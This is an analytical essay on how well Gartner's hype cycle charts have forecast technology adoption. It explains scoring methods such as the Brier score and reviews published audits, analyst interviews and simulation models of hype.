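# How accurate technology maturity charts have been, and what that implies for AI forecasts

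## What maturity charts claim and how a forecast is scored

A technology maturity chart places new technologies on a curve from first appearance to mainstream use. Businesses use these charts to decide what to buy and when. The best known is the hype cycle, which the research and advisory firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Gartner estimates how long each technology on a hype cycle will take to reach mainstream use, such as "2 to 5 years".

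Before anyone can score a hype cycle forecast by waiting five years and checking the outcome, someone has to decide what share of users makes a technology mainstream, whether an arrival after 18 months counts as a hit or a miss, and how sure Gartner meant to sound. Forecasting researchers have standard tools for these problems, but the tools only work on forecasts that contain certain information, so we first look at what a hype cycle contains.

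### The hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first hype cycle. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, her colleague Mark Raskino said Fenn had noticed that interest in a new technology would rise and then fall, and that the technology often dropped out of sight before starting to reappear after a year or two. She drew the rise, the fall and the second rise as one line.

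The line has five phases. The first, the innovation trigger, is an event such as a breakthrough or a product launch that gets people talking, usually before anyone can buy a working product. Publicity then grows faster than the evidence that the technology works, up to the peak of inflated expectations. Products exist by now, but they are expensive and awkward. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), a guide for Gartner's clients, mentions Bluetooth headsets that cost 200 dollars in 2002, though the chips inside would probably end up costing about 5 dollars. In the trough of disillusionment, early projects fail in public, the press loses interest and weaker suppliers merge or go under. On the slope of enlightenment, better products appear and more firms learn where the technology is useful. Mainstream adoption begins at the plateau of productivity.

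This shape is the sum of two simpler curves. One is a bell curve of expectations, which Raskino described as a wave of social excitement that rises and falls like a fad. The other is an S-curve of maturity, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as the technology improves and people take it up. Early on, the S-curve is close to zero, so the line follows the bell curve. Later, the excitement has died away and the line follows the S-curve. The trough lies between these two periods, when people have stopped believing in the technology and it does not yet work well enough to win them back.

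The axes have changed over the years. Linden and Fenn plotted visibility against maturity. Raskino said that Gartner came to see visibility as a symptom and renamed the vertical axis "expectations", meaning people's belief in a technology's future value. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) keeps expectations on the vertical axis and relates them to the innovation's proven value over time on the horizontal axis. Heights also can't be compared across technologies, because Linden and Fenn put each one on its own scale. A niche networking method at its peak may get far less attention than a consumer product halfway up.

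Distance along the curve does not correspond to a fixed number of years. Two technologies can sit side by side in the trough when one will leave it in two years and the other in twenty. Gartner therefore adds a time-to-plateau label, with bands of less than 2 years, 2 to 5, 5 to 10 and more than 10, and a separate mark for technologies it expects to become obsolete before reaching the plateau. The position on the curve is a judgement about the present, which analysts reach by consensus. Only the label makes a dated prediction that can later prove wrong.

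### Expectations, adoption and capability

A position on the hype cycle involves at least three quantities, so it is not a single measure of progress. Expectations are what people believe a technology will be worth, adoption is the share of possible users who have taken it up, and capability is what the technology can do. One can rise while another falls or stands still.

Linden and Fenn describe many cases in which expectations, capability and adoption don't move together. At the peak, by their account, expectations are at their highest while hardly anyone has adopted the technology and the products perform poorly. In the trough, expectations collapse, yet capability often improves because the surviving suppliers fix what their first customers complained about. The performance and adoption of instant messaging and text messaging took off before the hype peaked, or along with it. Linden and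 Fenn also describe "ghost" technologies, such as Internet terminals and interactive television, which basically worked but which too few people wanted.

Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, point out that most of the hype curve comes before the adoption curve has properly begun. An adoption curve is therefore of little use for prediction until adoption starts. The hype cycle covers that earlier period, but its measure is vaguer. Shi and Herniman complain that users of the model switch between expectations and visibility on the vertical axis, and that researchers have used patents, media coverage or media searches as proxies for both. They also describe how Alkemade and Suurs tried to measure expectations more directly, by collecting several thousand public statements of expectation about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008. Alkemade and Suurs found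 signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels they followed. The statements are good evidence of what people expected, but not of how many drivers would use the fuels.

A time-to-plateau label is a forecast of adoption, so it is wrong if the technology gets much better but doesn't win many users within the stated period. A capability forecast, such as a prediction that a computer program will pass a certain exam by a certain year, can come true even if nobody adopts the program. Many predictions about AI are capability forecasts, and a good record on one kind of forecast is weak evidence about the other.

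### What counts as mainstream

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Criteria for "rain in Boston tomorrow" must specify a gauge, its location and a minimum reading, and criteria for "mainstream adoption" must specify much more.

Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at roughly 30 percent adoption by the technology's target audience, although their diagram also counts people who are still adopting it. Gartner's public definition of the phases gives no number and describes the plateau only as where "mainstream adoption starts to take off". Other explanations of the chart give their own figures. A description hosted by the Kentucky Department of Education puts the figure at 20 to 30 percent of the potential audience. In the University of Waterloo's *A Framework for Predicting Emerging Technology Adoption*, half of all adopters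 have adopted the technology at about the same point.

These percentages are also shares of different groups. If only half of a product's target audience ever adopts it, half of its eventual adopters make up a quarter of that audience. The target audience can shrink during the forecast period. Linden and Fenn mention expert systems and fuzzy logic, which attracted great excitement in the 1980s and ended up in niches. Fuzzy logic quite possibly reached 30 percent of its niche, but almost certainly not 30 percent of the audience that enthusiasts originally had in mind.

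Sometimes it isn't clear which technology to look for when scoring a forecast. Raskino pointed out that renting out software over a network, once called ASP, is now called "software as a service". Whether an old forecast about ASP came true depends on whether the renamed version counts. Linden and Fenn describe technologies that split in two, as grid computing did, and others that are absorbed into larger products and no longer surveyed separately. One technology can also hold two positions at once. In 2003, Linden and Fenn placed speech recognition on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

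If a technology forecast to become mainstream in "2 to 5 years" does so after 18 months, it has arrived before the five-year deadline, but a strict reader would call the forecast wrong because it also ruled out anything under two years. Gartner also revises its charts every year, so each edition is a new forecast with its own deadline. If an entry is labelled "2 to 5 years" in four consecutive editions, a reader who checks only the last one will miss three earlier forecasts that were probably too optimistic.

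Forecasters can avoid these problems by using precise criteria. For example, they could write that by the end of 2031 at least 30 percent of American hospitals with more than 100 beds will use a given tool every week, according to a named survey. Two people checking the survey would agree on whether the forecast came true. But precise criteria are tedious to write, and they can fail to capture what people cared about. The tool might transform small clinics and leave large hospitals untouched.

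### Scoring ten entries

Even with perfect criteria, a forecast of "2 to 5 years" comes without a probability, so readers can't tell how surprised to be when the technology is late.

The usual test of stated probabilities is calibration, the match between the probabilities and what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the events they gave a 70 percent chance occur. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so one technology arriving late can't show that 70 percent was the wrong probability.

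The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts a figure on each forecast and averages them. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between that and the stated probability, and square it:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens. (It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe.)

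In an invented example, a chart labels ten entries "2 to 5 years", and two of them reach the plateau in time. Suppose a reader takes the label to mean an 80 percent chance, which seems a fair reading of a flat statement from a firm of experts. Each of the two hits adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each of the eight misses adds 0.8², or 0.64. The total is 5.20, and the average, or Brier score, is 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50 percent throughout. If the chart had given each entry a 20 percent chance, each hit would have added 0.64 and each miss only 0.04, for a total of 1.60 and a Brier score of 0.16.

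When every entry gets the same probability, the score equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f), where p is the stated probability and f is the share of events that happened. The first term is the penalty for bad calibration. In the example f is 0.2, so this penalty is 0.36 for the 80 percent reading and 0 for the 20 percent reading. The second term is 0.16 for both readings, which is the lowest score that any single probability applied to all ten entries can get.

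A forecaster has to distinguish between the entries to score below 0.16. If a better-informed analyst had given four of the ten a 50 percent chance and the other six no chance, and both arrivals were among the four, that analyst would also be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.10. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, since a forecaster can have it by knowing only the average arrival rate.

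Ten entries is a small sample, so luck may explain some of the result. If each entry had an 80 percent chance of arriving and the outcomes were independent, two or fewer would arrive about once in 13,000 tries, so that reading can be rejected. If each had a 50 percent chance, two or fewer would arrive about once in 18 tries, which is suspicious but far from proof. The outcomes are not fully independent either, because one recession can delay all ten purchases. Scoring more entries would help, and many are available. The Irish Times reported that Gartner produced 90 hype cycles in a single year and had 1,963 item profiles.

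The test of "mainstream" can also vary. Suppose four of the ten invented entries reach 20 percent of their target audience within five years, two reach 30 percent and none reaches half.

| Share of target audience that counts as mainstream | Entries on time | Brier score if the label means 80% | Brier score if the label means 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 2 of 10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
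| 50% | 0 of 10 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The same ten labels and ten histories can produce anything from a near-perfect score to a very poor one, because the reader has to choose the probability and the test of "mainstream", and also decide to read the deadline as "within five years". The chart can't be scored until someone makes those choices, and a defender or critic can always make them afterwards to get the score they want.

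It is fair to score the hype cycle's time labels as forecasts. Gartner tells clients that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", and a company that puts off a purchase because of a "5 to 10 years" label is treating it as a forecast. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, gave the model's proclaimed capacity to forecast as a reason for reviewing it. Gartner does attach a notice that its publications are opinions, which readers should not take as statements of fact, and Linden and Fenn called the hype cycle an educational tool and recommended other methods for choosing between technologies. These caveats are a poor defence of the labels, though they are a reasonable defence of the curve, whose main lesson is to be wary of fashion in both directions.

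### Which cases to compare with

A forecast of 20 percent would have scored well on the invented chart, but an analyst has to find such a number before the outcomes are known. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. According to Raskino, about 40 percent of the innovations that Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau, and the rest get stuck along the way.

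That figure has no time limit. The share that arrives within five years of joining the chart must be smaller, by an amount that depends on how long the journey takes. Estimates from Gartner's own people vary widely. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for slow ones. Raskino said 10 to 30 years, and estimated that customer relationship management, the practice of tracking a firm's dealings with each customer, took about 20. According to Gartner's 2024 text, an innovation often gets through in three to five years. A "2 to 5 years" label on a newcomer is therefore close to the ordinary case if the 2024 text is right, but a bold claim if Raskino is right.

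The 40 percent also covers everything Gartner follows, including technologies that have barely left the laboratory. Analysts think entries labeled "2 to 5 years" are close to maturity, so their success rate could well be higher. The most useful base rate would be the record of earlier entries with the same label, which someone would have to compile from old charts.

An analyst can define "the same kind" more or less narrowly. Linden and Fenn list signs that a technology will be slow to mature: it needs new infrastructure, as fuel cells need a distribution network; it depends on regulation or scarce skills; or public fascination with it has run far ahead of what it can do, as they said of artificial intelligence. Grouping technologies by one of these signs gives a more relevant base rate but leaves fewer past cases, and at some point the analyst is guessing from three or four examples.

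Survivorship bias, the error of judging a pattern only from the cases that lasted, is a particular danger with hype cycles because the line on the chart always ends on the plateau. If Raskino's figure is right, more than half of the innovations that start along that line never get there. Readers looking for examples will think of e-mail and the Internet, which survived, but few will think of VoxML, an early language for voice services that Linden and Fenn list as extinct because VoiceML overtook it.

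The same bias can ruin a check of the charts. Someone who starts from the technologies that are mainstream today and looks up their old labels will overestimate the charts' accuracy, because everything that failed is missing from the list. The sounder method is to take an old chart and follow every entry on it. That is more work because Gartner drops entries over the years, and the checker has to find out from other evidence whether each dropped technology failed, changed its name or became too ordinary to mention.

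## Audits of published hype cycles

In late 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, looked for a retrospective of Gartner's hype cycles, found nothing useful and decided to write one. He had spent twenty years building and marketing products for technology companies such as VMware and Netscape, and he read the chart every year, he writes in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). He had missed a 2010 audit by two Stanford researchers, but it covered a much narrower set of charts.

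### Mullany's reading of the emerging-technology charts

Mullany reviewed the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, Gartner's annual chart of new technologies from every field, back to its first edition in 1995. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on it, only a handful moved along the curve roughly as Gartner draws it. Many appeared in only one edition, and the charts missed several of the period's major technologies or added them late. Icon Ventures, summarizing his article, says the predictions held up "Not that well".

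The technologies on the 1995 chart had different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of building software out of self-contained parts, became commonplace, while emergent computing dropped out of public view. Speech recognition looked almost mature in 1995, but eight years later Linden and Fenn still placed it in the trough for desktop computers. By the mid-2010s, about twenty years after the 1995 chart, it was the only technology on the plateau of the latest chart, as described in WHYY's *Believe the hype*.

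Gartner has also underestimated some technologies that succeeded. WHYY calls tablets a big miss because Gartner expected them to mature much more slowly than they did. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain, points out that smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, without having passed through the peak. The charts would have given clients no early warning of either product.

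Mullany concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the hype cycle. He thinks people believe in the curve because of survivorship bias, and because they unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

His count has some problems. Disappearing from the emerging-technologies chart is weak evidence of failure. That chart has room for a few dozen entries, and Gartner (2016) advertised that year's set of hype cycles as drawing on more than 2,000 technologies. An analyst who wants space for something new can drop an entry that carries on quietly on a specialist chart. The number of one-year entries is therefore a measure of turnover on one chart at least as much as of the death rate of technologies. (Turnover still matters to a manager who reads only that chart, because he or she gets one forecast and no follow-up.)

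Many of the 200 technologies also hadn't had time to finish the cycle. One that first appeared in 2014 could hardly have reached the plateau by 2016, so it should count as neither a success nor a failure. Whether a technology "moved as drawn" was Mullany's own judgement. A more generous reader might count ten or fifteen where Mullany counted a handful, but that would still be well under a tenth of the total.

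### The Economist's count

In August 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's data and estimated, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, that perhaps a fifth of technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others came into wide use without the ups and downs, and others boomed, crashed and did not recover. The Economist estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough did not rise again.

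If the fifth that completed the cycle are the four in ten that climbed out after falling into the trough, then about half of all the technologies fell into it (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). The other half succeeded without crashing, faded before they could crash, or were still on the way up.

Raskino's estimate that 40 percent of innovations reach the plateau matches The Economist's four in ten only by coincidence, because Raskino was counting arrivals by any route, out of everything Gartner tracks. Both figures could be right if a fifth of technologies arrive through the trough and another fifth by a calmer route. In that case, Gartner has a fair idea of how many technologies succeed but a poor idea of how they usually get there.

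Two more tallies come from Christian Dahlen, who writes about corporate technology strategy. Dahlen (2025) says in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line* that 31 percent of technologies at the peak ever reach mainstream adoption, and that those that do take more than seven years on average after the peak. His article *The Fog of Technology* puts the share of all tracked technologies that reach adoption at 18 percent. Neither article explains how he counted, so these tallies are weaker evidence than the other two. The two shares are at least consistent, since a technology that reaches the peak has already outlasted some of its rivals.

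| Source | Out of | Share | What that share did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raskino, in The Irish Times | All innovations Gartner tracks | About 40% | Reached the plateau |
| The Economist | All technologies in its data | About 20% | Went through the whole cycle |
| The Economist | Technologies that fell into the trough | About 40% | Rose again |
| Dahlen | Technologies at the peak | 31% | Reached mainstream adoption |
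| *The Fog of Technology* | All tracked technologies | 18% | Reached the adoption phase |

### Who decides that a technology recovered

Each of these shares depends on someone's often debatable judgment about which technologies came back. Raskino's own example is RFID, the radio tags that let a reader identify an object at a distance. Early enthusiasts claimed a huge variety of uses for it, but it settled into narrower ones, such as tracking products in warehouses and on shop shelves. An auditor could count RFID as a success for its use in warehouses, or as a disappointment for falling short of the early claims.

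Raskino, a Gartner analyst, placed cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage over the Internet, at the very top of the peak and worried that its vague name was making it stall. Another Gartner analyst, Hung LeHong, told WHYY that the market had turned negative on it. In Gartner's positions the technology rose, fell and recovered, but businesses bought more of it every year. Cloud computing could therefore be among the best examples of the hype cycle or a counterexample to it, depending on whether an auditor tracks expectations or adoption.

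The date of the audit matters too. Someone who checked speech recognition in 2005 would probably have classed it as stuck, but someone who checked in 2015 would have counted it as recovered. Dahlen puts the time from peak to adoption at seven years or more, so a technology that peaked in 2020 would not have been due for adoption by 2024. If The Economist counted such recent cases as failures to rise, its figure of six in ten is somewhat higher than the final share will be. The figure is best read as the share that had not risen by 2024.

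### Forty-six energy technologies

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, avoided part of this problem by staying within one industry. They followed the 46 technologies on Gartner's hype cycles for the energy and utility sector from edition to edition between 2003 and 2009. A specialist chart suits this kind of study better than the emerging-technologies chart because Gartner has less reason to remove entries to make room for more exciting ones.

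The 46 technologies moved at an average of 0.23 stages a year. At that speed, a technology would need about 21.8 years to get through the curve's five stages. Gartner gives five to eight years as normal. In the six years between the first chart and the last, a technology on Gartner's schedule should have covered roughly four stages or all five, but at the measured speed it covered about 1.4.

Four of the technologies entered the charts only at the last stage, so Gartner never forecast their rise. Most of the 46 vanished before they reached that stage. Dedehayir and Steinert wrote mildly of "incongruences" in Gartner's reports, while Steinert and Leifer said they must strongly criticize the approach. Steinert and Leifer proposed that Gartner base the curve on a mathematical model so that its analysts could place technologies by measurement.

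The figure of 21.8 years is less certain than it looks, because the technologies that vanished affect it and the charts don't show whether they raise or lower it. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of ten technologies, five advance one stage a year and reach the end in five years, while the other five never move. An auditor divides the total number of stages moved by the total number of years the technologies spent on the chart, then calculates how long five stages would take at that speed.

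| What the publisher does | Stages moved | Total years on the chart | Stages a year | Implied length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the five stuck entries for six years | 25 | 55 | 0.45 | 11 years |
| Drops the stuck entries after one year | 25 | 30 | 0.83 | 6 years |
| Keeps the stuck entries for six years, drops the fast ones after two | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 20 years |

The technologies behave identically in all three rows, and only the publisher's habits differ. If Gartner tends to drop failures, the real pace of the energy technologies was slower than 0.23 stages a year. If it tends to drop successes once they become ordinary, the real pace was faster. Steinert's data would need to include why each technology disappeared from the charts to settle this.

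The example also shows that the implied length may describe no technology at all. In all three rows, half of the technologies take five years and half never arrive, so none takes 6, 11 or 20 years. The 21.8-year figure therefore shows that the charts, taken as a whole, moved at roughly a third of the speed that Gartner's norm implies, not how long an energy technology needs to become mainstream. An auditor would need quite extreme assumptions about the vanished entries to close that gap.

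The result is much weaker evidence about software. Linden and Fenn warned that technologies mature slowly when they need new infrastructure or depend on regulation, and most energy technologies do both. Steinert and Leifer looked more closely at tidal power, photovoltaic generation, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. A utility expects to run a power station for decades and can't replace it just because a better design has come out, whereas a software firm can deliver a new version to every customer overnight. Linden and Fenn allowed slow technologies one or two decades, so 21.8 years is only a little longer than they would have predicted for energy. Dahlen's tally gives 11 years or more from inception to adoption, but it counts only successful technologies, while the Steinert figure includes technologies whether or not they succeeded.

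The effective sample is also smaller than 46 because the technologies share customers, regulators and fuel prices, and all went through the 2008–2009 recession.

### Tests on news and search counts

Researchers have also tested the hype cycle without Gartner's charts, by counting how many news articles mention a technology each year, or how many people search for it, and looking for a rise, a fall and a second rise. Steinert and Leifer did this for their three energy technologies. Dedehayir and Steinert reviewed 23 published tests of this kind. The original researchers saw a hype cycle in nine of the 23, while the reviewers, looking at the same results, saw the pattern in four of them.

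So the reviewers rejected at least five of the nine reported cycles. To see how researchers could disagree about a cycle, suppose newspapers mention a technology 100 times in one year, then 400, 250 and 300 times in the next three. A researcher who requires a clear recovery would not count the last rise, because 300 is barely above 250 and far below the peak. Another would call it the start of the slope of enlightenment. Both readings are possible unless researchers set a rule in advance for how deep the dip and how strong the rebound must be.

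Chance can also produce the shape. Four different numbers can come in 24 orders, and 5 of those rise, fall and rise again, so randomly shuffling four yearly counts would produce a "hype cycle" about 21 percent of the time. Real news counts aren't random shuffles, because one busy year tends to follow another, so this doesn't mean that the four surviving cases are accidents, but 4 out of 23, or 17 percent, is not an impressive rate for a pattern that chance produces this easily.

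The 23 tests probably also make the hype cycle look more accurate than it is. Researchers who study hype tend to pick technologies they have heard a lot about, which are the most likely to have had a peak. A random sample would include many that newspapers never covered. Even a clear rise, fall and second rise in news coverage shows only how attention changed.

Writers outside this small literature often assume that someone has confirmed the curve. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), which tries to derive the curve from a mathematical model, notes that the hype cycle's popularity seems to justify it, though researchers have had little luck verifying it by experiment. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) says a study of 151 technologies demonstrated that most of them pass through all five stages.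 That study is *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020). Its abstract describes six indexes that rank the technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017, with augmented reality, human augmentation and quantum computing at the top. The abstract mentions no comparison with what happened to the technologies, and a ranking built from the charts can't show whether the charts were right. Ten editions would also be too few to show most technologies completing a cycle, unless nearly all of them were on the chart from the start and moved as fast as Gartner predicted.

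### Gartner's defence

Gartner's standard defence is that the chart shows a typical path and was never meant to fit every case. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* repeats the wording that hype cycles "characterize the typical progression of innovation". This is a reasonable defence of a teaching diagram, because individual exceptions don't disprove a typical pattern.

But Gartner's guide for clients that June went further, saying that most innovations go from inflated expectations through disillusionment to mainstream adoption (Gartner, 2024). The Economist estimated that a fifth do. Even if the true share were twice that, it would be 40%, which is still not most innovations.

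Limiting the hype cycle to technologies that get hyped makes the first half of the curve more accurate, since excitement followed by disappointment is common. But only four in ten of the technologies that reach the trough come out, so the second half is still not typical. According to Gerard, Gartner added the recovery. He traces the graph to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick in *Enterprise Systems Journal*, which observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick admitted that he had not quantified this, and he did not assume that technologies go on to recover.

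Gartner's "obsolete before plateau" mark covers innovations that will "fail in the market or be overtaken by competing solutions", as Gerard quotes the 2018 guide. Counting these marks is a way to test a chart as a whole, even when nobody can say which entries are wrong. If about six in ten innovations get stuck, as Raskino says, analysts should expect roughly that share of the entries on a broad chart to fail. A chart that gives nearly every entry a date for reaching the plateau is therefore too optimistic overall. Gartner's analysts probably can't tell in advance which technologies will fail, which is a good reason to publish a probability with each date.

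### The predictions that carry dates

Gartner also makes predictions in ordinary sentences, of the form "by year X, a given share of companies will do Y", and it once attached probabilities to some of them. Mullany, The Economist, and Steinert and his two co-authors all used positions on the curve, so their results don't cover these predictions. The predictions are in some ways Gartner's best material for an audit, because they have a deadline and often a threshold, and those with a probability can be scored with the Brier score.

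An auditor would have to collect every prediction from a given year, including the dull ones, and then look up the outcomes, which may be the hardest part. Public statistics rarely include the share of large companies that use a particular kind of software, and sometimes the only survey that could be used to check one of Gartner's predictions will be Gartner's own.

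## How the charts are made: interviews and simulations

The audits found that few technologies moved along the curve as Gartner drew it, but they can't explain why, because the published charts leave out the discussions behind each position. *Leveraging Sentiment–Topic Analysis for Understanding the Psychological Role of Hype* calls the way Gartner applies its model a "black box". Researchers who study technology markets have learned a little about the process by interviewing Fenn and at least seven other Gartner analysts, whom they did not name. Other researchers have written simulations in which a hype curve arises from a few assumptions about people and technologies. These simulations help us judge how strong the evidence from a position on the curve is.

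### How an entry gets its place

Fenn published the first hype cycle as a one-off research note. It became an annual product after clients kept asking her at conferences whether she would update it. She modelled the names of the phases on John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, a 17th-century allegory in which a traveller struggles through a swamp called the Slough of Despond and eventually reaches the Celestial City. She also drew on theories of long economic waves. In those theories booms and slumps keep alternating, but she drew her curve to recover and settle on a plateau, so the recovery is part of its design.

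Each technology on the chart is a dot, and each dot has an owner, usually the analyst who follows that technology. A chart has three or four named authors, who own only some of its dots. One analyst recalled owning four or five on a chart of about 25. The authors have to collect the rest from colleagues, which one of them compared to herding cats. The analyst who recalled owning four or five dots estimated that 50 or 60 people argue over a typical chart, and that as many as 400 may have a say in some.

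The owners draw on financial forecasts, estimates of market penetration, examples of use, briefings from vendors, talks with clients, press coverage and Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. Only market penetration measures adoption directly. Press coverage and search traffic measure attention, and briefings mostly reflect the vendors' enthusiasm. One analyst called the final placement a "judgment call". Colleagues demand evidence and expect the owner to defend the position, though another analyst admitted that the evidence is hard to find.

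Gartner tells clients that the result is an "objective map", and Linden and Fenn called the charts a scorecard for separating hype from reality. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* promises to show leaders "where progress is real". Group judgments can be good because errors tend to cancel out when people estimate independently. But Gartner's analysts hear one another's arguments as they negotiate, and probably many of the same vendor briefings, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. If two groups of Gartner analysts independently placed the same 25 technologies, the differences between their charts would show how much the positions depend on who was in the meeting.

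The analysts see themselves as a check on enthusiasm. One said that the charts' main purpose is to remind people that early investments are risky, and another that vendors always try to make everything look wonderful. The analysts also worry about their own enthusiasm, and experienced ones warn newcomers against falling in love with the technology they cover. One said that less experienced colleagues feel they must move their dots every year, sometimes without evidence of more adoption. Peer review is meant to catch this.

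Fenn also worries about companies moving too late, and thinks this puts their survival at risk more often than moving too early. Gartner therefore sorts its clients into aggressive, moderate and conservative buyers, and gives them different advice about the same technology. An aggressive buyer might adopt it as it enters the trough, while a conservative one waits. This advice can be useful even if the dates are rough, so a chart that helps buyers can still be a poor record of forecasts.

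### Dots that don't move back

One analyst said that a dot, once placed, never moves to an earlier point on the curve, because "that's admitting you're wrong, I guess". If analysts have moved a technology along the curve too soon, they leave the dot where it is and wait for the market to catch up.

A small yearly chance of error adds up quickly when a dot can't move back. Suppose a technology is stuck, and each year its analyst has a 20 percent chance of mistaking publicity for progress and moving the dot forward. If the analyst corrected every mistake the next year, the dot would be too far forward about 20 percent of the time. Without corrections, the chance that it is too far forward is 49 percent after three editions and 67 percent after five.

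If Gartner followed this rule on its energy charts, the 46 technologies that Steinert and Leifer tracked progressed even more slowly than the charts showed. But analysts who know they can't move a dot back may also wait too long to move it forward, which would make technologies look slower than they were. As the analyst described it, the rule covers only positions, so an owner could still lengthen the time-to-plateau label the next year. The labels may therefore be a more reliable record than the positions.

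Gartner has broken the rule at least once. On its AI chart, edge AI (which runs on local devices) and cloud AI services (which companies rent over the Internet) moved forward in 2023 and back in 2024. This confused some people in the market, and Gartner's analysts presented the moves as refinements. In its article on the 2026 AI chart, Gartner (2026) mentions technologies that are "repositioned on the cycle", which could mean a move in either direction.

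Another analyst described entries that stayed on a chart for so long that colleagues called them "perennial favourites". An analyst who has built a reputation on a technology is reluctant to see it removed. Gartner responded by limiting entries to three years, to make room for new ones. The limit keeps the chart fresh but makes it less useful as a record of forecasts, because an entry first labelled "5 to 10 years" will be gone at least two years before the forecast can come true.

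The two rules probably belong to different charts. The analyst who described the ban on moving back said that usually only two new technologies join each year, but a chart with a three-year limit needs about eight a year to stay at 25 dots. The evidence for each rule is therefore one analyst's description of part of Gartner's output, and an auditor should find out which rules a particular chart followed before drawing conclusions from a missing dot.

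Outsiders also have trouble interpreting a missing dot. When Gartner dropped "big data", the analysis of very large data sets, people in that industry were reportedly mortified, and commentators wondered whether the technology had stalled. Gartner may have dropped it only because it had reached a three-year limit.

Analysts themselves cite the smartphone as a miss, and they tell new colleagues to remember it. One recalled people asking who would ever pay for such a thing. Another could not remember whether anyone at Gartner had pointed out how important it would be, and dated Nokia's N95, which went on sale in 2007, to around the turn of the century. Memories like these are better evidence of what analysts regret than of what the charts contained. Gerard, who checked the charts, found smartphones on them from 2006.

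### Who the charts have to please

Gartner depends on clients renewing their subscriptions. Subscribers want a chart that covers the technologies people are talking about this year, and analysts say they choose entries for their relevance to that audience. New entries also give analysts and clients something to discuss. A list of old misses would give clients a reason to cancel, so the record of past forecasts can get little attention even if Gartner and its subscribers act in good faith.

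Clients sometimes complain. One told an analyst that Gartner had said a technology would move at a certain speed, but that it had languished after the client bought it early. The analyst said he became more careful with experience. Such complaints come from clients who bought too soon. Clients who waited too long may never find out what they lost by waiting, and are less likely to blame a chart. If complaints strongly influenced Gartner's dates, we would expect the dates to err on the late side, but the audits suggest they are mostly too early.

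The charts can also change what they predict. One analyst said that vendors sometimes alter their plans to fit a chart, and another said that big American banks had used hype cycles to help decide how to spend their innovation budgets. Placing a technology on the slope of enlightenment could attract buyers, and placing it in the trough could scare them away. Either way, the chart would seem to have predicted an outcome that it had partly caused. This influence is probably modest, because more technologies would have followed the curve if the charts could steer whole markets. The evidence for it is anecdotal and comes mostly from people whose work becomes more important if it is true.

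### Simulations of a hype curve

*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) notes that researchers have only sketched how the hype cycle's two component curves, expectations and maturity, interact. Building a simulation requires specifying that interaction, which makes it possible to see which assumption produces which part of the hype cycle.

*Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) simulates only the excitement about a new technology. In the model, enthusiastic opinions enter a public pool at a steady rate, and experts read them one at a time, starting with the one that has waited longest. If an opinion has waited less than a fixed period, it is still enthusiastic, and the expert returns it to the back of the queue. After that period, bad news has had time to make it skeptical, and the expert discards it. The number of opinions in the pool represents the public's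 expectations.

Suppose that ten new opinions arrive each week, that the experts read 30 a week, and that an opinion turns skeptical after 20 weeks. At first the queue is short, so the experts return everything they read and the pool grows by ten a week. By week 60 it holds 600 opinions, which take 20 weeks to read, so opinions that join the queue then will have turned skeptical by the time anyone reads them. The experts reach the first of these in week 80, when the pool has grown to 800. From then on they throw away 30 a week while only ten arrive, and by week 110 the pool is down to 200.

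The crash comes from the delay between the queue getting too long and the experts noticing. The model doesn't represent how well the technology works, so an excellent technology and a useless one would produce the same peak and crash. Hashemi and colleagues leave technical maturity out on purpose, and their model has no recovery to a plateau. They use only one cycle of a process that would otherwise repeat. In the example, the pool would start growing again after week 110, return to 800 around week 170 and then collapse again.

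Hashemi and colleagues don't compare the model with data on a real technology. They point out that its three adjustable numbers can reproduce the size of a hype curve's rise, the size of its fall and its total length. With as many adjustable numbers as measurements, a good fit is almost guaranteed, so a good fit would be poor evidence that opinions really spread this way.

They also ask how soon an observer could tell that the peak has passed. Waiting for stronger evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. Under the rule they borrow from statistics, an observer who accepts one false alarm per 100 units of time detects the turn after about 3.3 units on average, and one who accepts a false alarm per 1,000 units detects it after about 5.4. (A unit is longer when the data are noisier.) By this calculation, cutting false alarms tenfold adds only about two units of delay, but the observer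 has to know in advance how fast expectations were growing, how noisy the data are and how sharp a slowdown to look for. An analyst following a new technology has only rough guesses about all three.

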